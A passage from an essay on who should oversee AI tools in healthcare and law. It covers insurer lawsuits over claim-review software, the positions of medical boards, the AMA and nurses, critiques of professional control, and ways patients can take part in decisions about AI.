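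The plaintiffs also have to prove a loss. One of their theories is that members overpaid for their plans because they didn't get the review they were promised (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026). UnitedHealth wants to answer with the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that it had raised this defense too late, but the judge allowed it on September 1, 2026 (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

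The court's May *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31 to ask to represent all affected members and set a trial-ready date of around December 6, 2027. Those dates may have changed, because the judge asked for new proposals in September and Georgetown Law lists another scheduling order on September 18. Humana faces a similar suit over the same tool, and Cigna faces one over a different system that allegedly let its doctors deny claims in batches at about one per second.

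### What medical boards, doctors and nurses want

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the boards that license and discipline American doctors. In guidance adopted in April 2024, it holds doctors responsible for how they use AI. Doctors should be ready to explain why following a tool's recommendation met the standard of care, or to justify departing from it. This fits the boards' powers, since they can discipline doctors but not software companies or, in most cases, hospitals. Applied strictly, though, the guidance would put responsibility on the person with the least control over the tool.

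The American Medical Association (AMA) wants to limit doctors' liability. Under a policy it adopted in 2019, liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a tool's risks and prevent harm. Developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for failures and insure themselves against it. If an employer or insurer requires doctors to use a tool and this prevents them from reducing the risk, that employer or insurer should be liable. That principle seems right, and it would suit a ward where nobody can turn the alert off. It would also benefit the AMA's members, who would keep the final decision while others took on more of the risk.

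National Nurses United, the largest American union of registered nurses, puts more emphasis on the power nurses have before a tool is introduced. It wants employers and developers to prove that a tool is safe before it is used on patients, and it wants nurses to be able to bargain over new technology and override it without punishment. In the union's 2024 survey of more than 2,300 nurses, 60 percent said they did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. Among nurses whose hospitals used software to rate how sick patients were, 69 percent said the ratings did not always match their own. The survey probably attracted nurses with complaints, and a mismatch doesn't show whether the nurse or the software was right. But nurses rarely sit on purchasing committees, so bargaining may be their best way to influence which tools are bought.

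All three organizations want the clinician to have the final say about a patient. They differ mainly over what responsibilities and protections should come with that authority. A board asks the doctor to accept responsibility, the AMA asks others to share it, and the nurses' union asks for a right to override the tool without punishment by employers, as in the bill California's governor vetoed.

### The case against professional control

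Richard and Daniel Susskind would see much of this as professions defending their territory. In a passage Delacroix quotes from *The Future of the Professions*, they call the professions "unaffordable, under-exploiting technology, disempowering, ethically challengeable, underperforming, and inscrutable." They draw on the sociologist Terence Johnson, who argued that professions keep their knowledge mysterious to protect a profitable monopoly. If most people can't afford a good lawyer, a rule that only lawyers may approve legal software could leave them with no help.

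The Susskinds also reject the idea that people need professionals of good character, arguing that "our primary need is only for a reliable outcome." This seriously challenges professional oversight, because a doctor's review of an excellent tool can make the outcome less reliable.

Money can affect oversight even when everybody means well. A surgeon on a hospital committee may sincerely doubt a tool that recommends fewer operations, and would also earn less if the hospital adopted it. Doctors' associations backed the laws that stop insurers from letting AI refuse care. Those laws protect patients, but they also protect payments to doctors, and some of the care insurers refuse is unnecessary.

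The race coefficient in the kidney equations and some judges' uneven use of risk scores show that practitioners also have biases, so a profession with the power to demand changes to a tool could demand bad ones.

Frank Pasquale replies that professionals also settle conflicts of values and take responsibility for the result. He argues in *New Laws of Robotics* that spending on health and education is also somebody's income, so making these services cheaper doesn't always benefit society. That is a reasonable warning about wages, but it won't persuade a tenant who can't afford a lawyer. Delacroix concedes more than Pasquale. She accepts that there is plenty of evidence that the professions are failing, and she takes seriously the charge that they discourage people from helping to solve their own problems.

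In his reply, Pasquale explains why a person should make decisions that involve values, but not why that person should be the professional. When the choice is between prolonging a patient's life and protecting its quality, the patient has a better claim to decide than the doctor.

### What say do patients and clients get?

Participants in the Houston focus groups said that patients had limited involvement in decisions about developing AI. Patient involvement was also limited in the study itself. Only two of its 19 participants were patient advocates, and neither was in the groups that discussed how the hospitals develop and use their tools.

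The least an institution can do is tell patients when it uses these tools. Patient advocates and ethicists in Houston generally wanted patients to know when AI helps with a diagnosis or treatment plan, and Texas now requires clinicians to disclose its use in diagnosis. Doctors worried that explaining it would take up the visit. One participant asked whether a surgeon should also need permission for each type of suture. That comparison is fair for a routine risk calculator, but not for a score used to decide whether a patient gets a nurse or a place in rehabilitation, because patients can't dispute a score they don't know about.

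The European Union's AI Act will require institutions to inform people when certain high-risk systems help make decisions about them, and will give some of those people a right to an explanation. A right to contest a decision has limits, because few people use the appeals they already have, and the sickest may be the least able to appeal.

Patients can have more influence before a tool goes into use. The task force that removed race from the kidney equation included patients, and a hospital could give patients votes on its AI committee. They would need to be paid for their time, and without training and access to the audit results, they would have to rely on what the professionals told them. Two patients on a committee also can't represent everyone the hospital treats.

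A corporation that buys millions of dollars of legal work can tell its outside lawyers which AI tools they may use. A defendant with a court-appointed lawyer has no such leverage, so public defenders' offices may need committees that include former clients.

In 2019 Sabine van der Veer and other researchers in England convened two citizens' juries, each made up of 18 members of the public who spent five days hearing evidence about AI. The researchers asked them to choose between accurate systems that nobody could explain and less accurate ones that came with explanations. The jurors mostly preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but gave explanations at least as much weight as accuracy for hiring and criminal justice.
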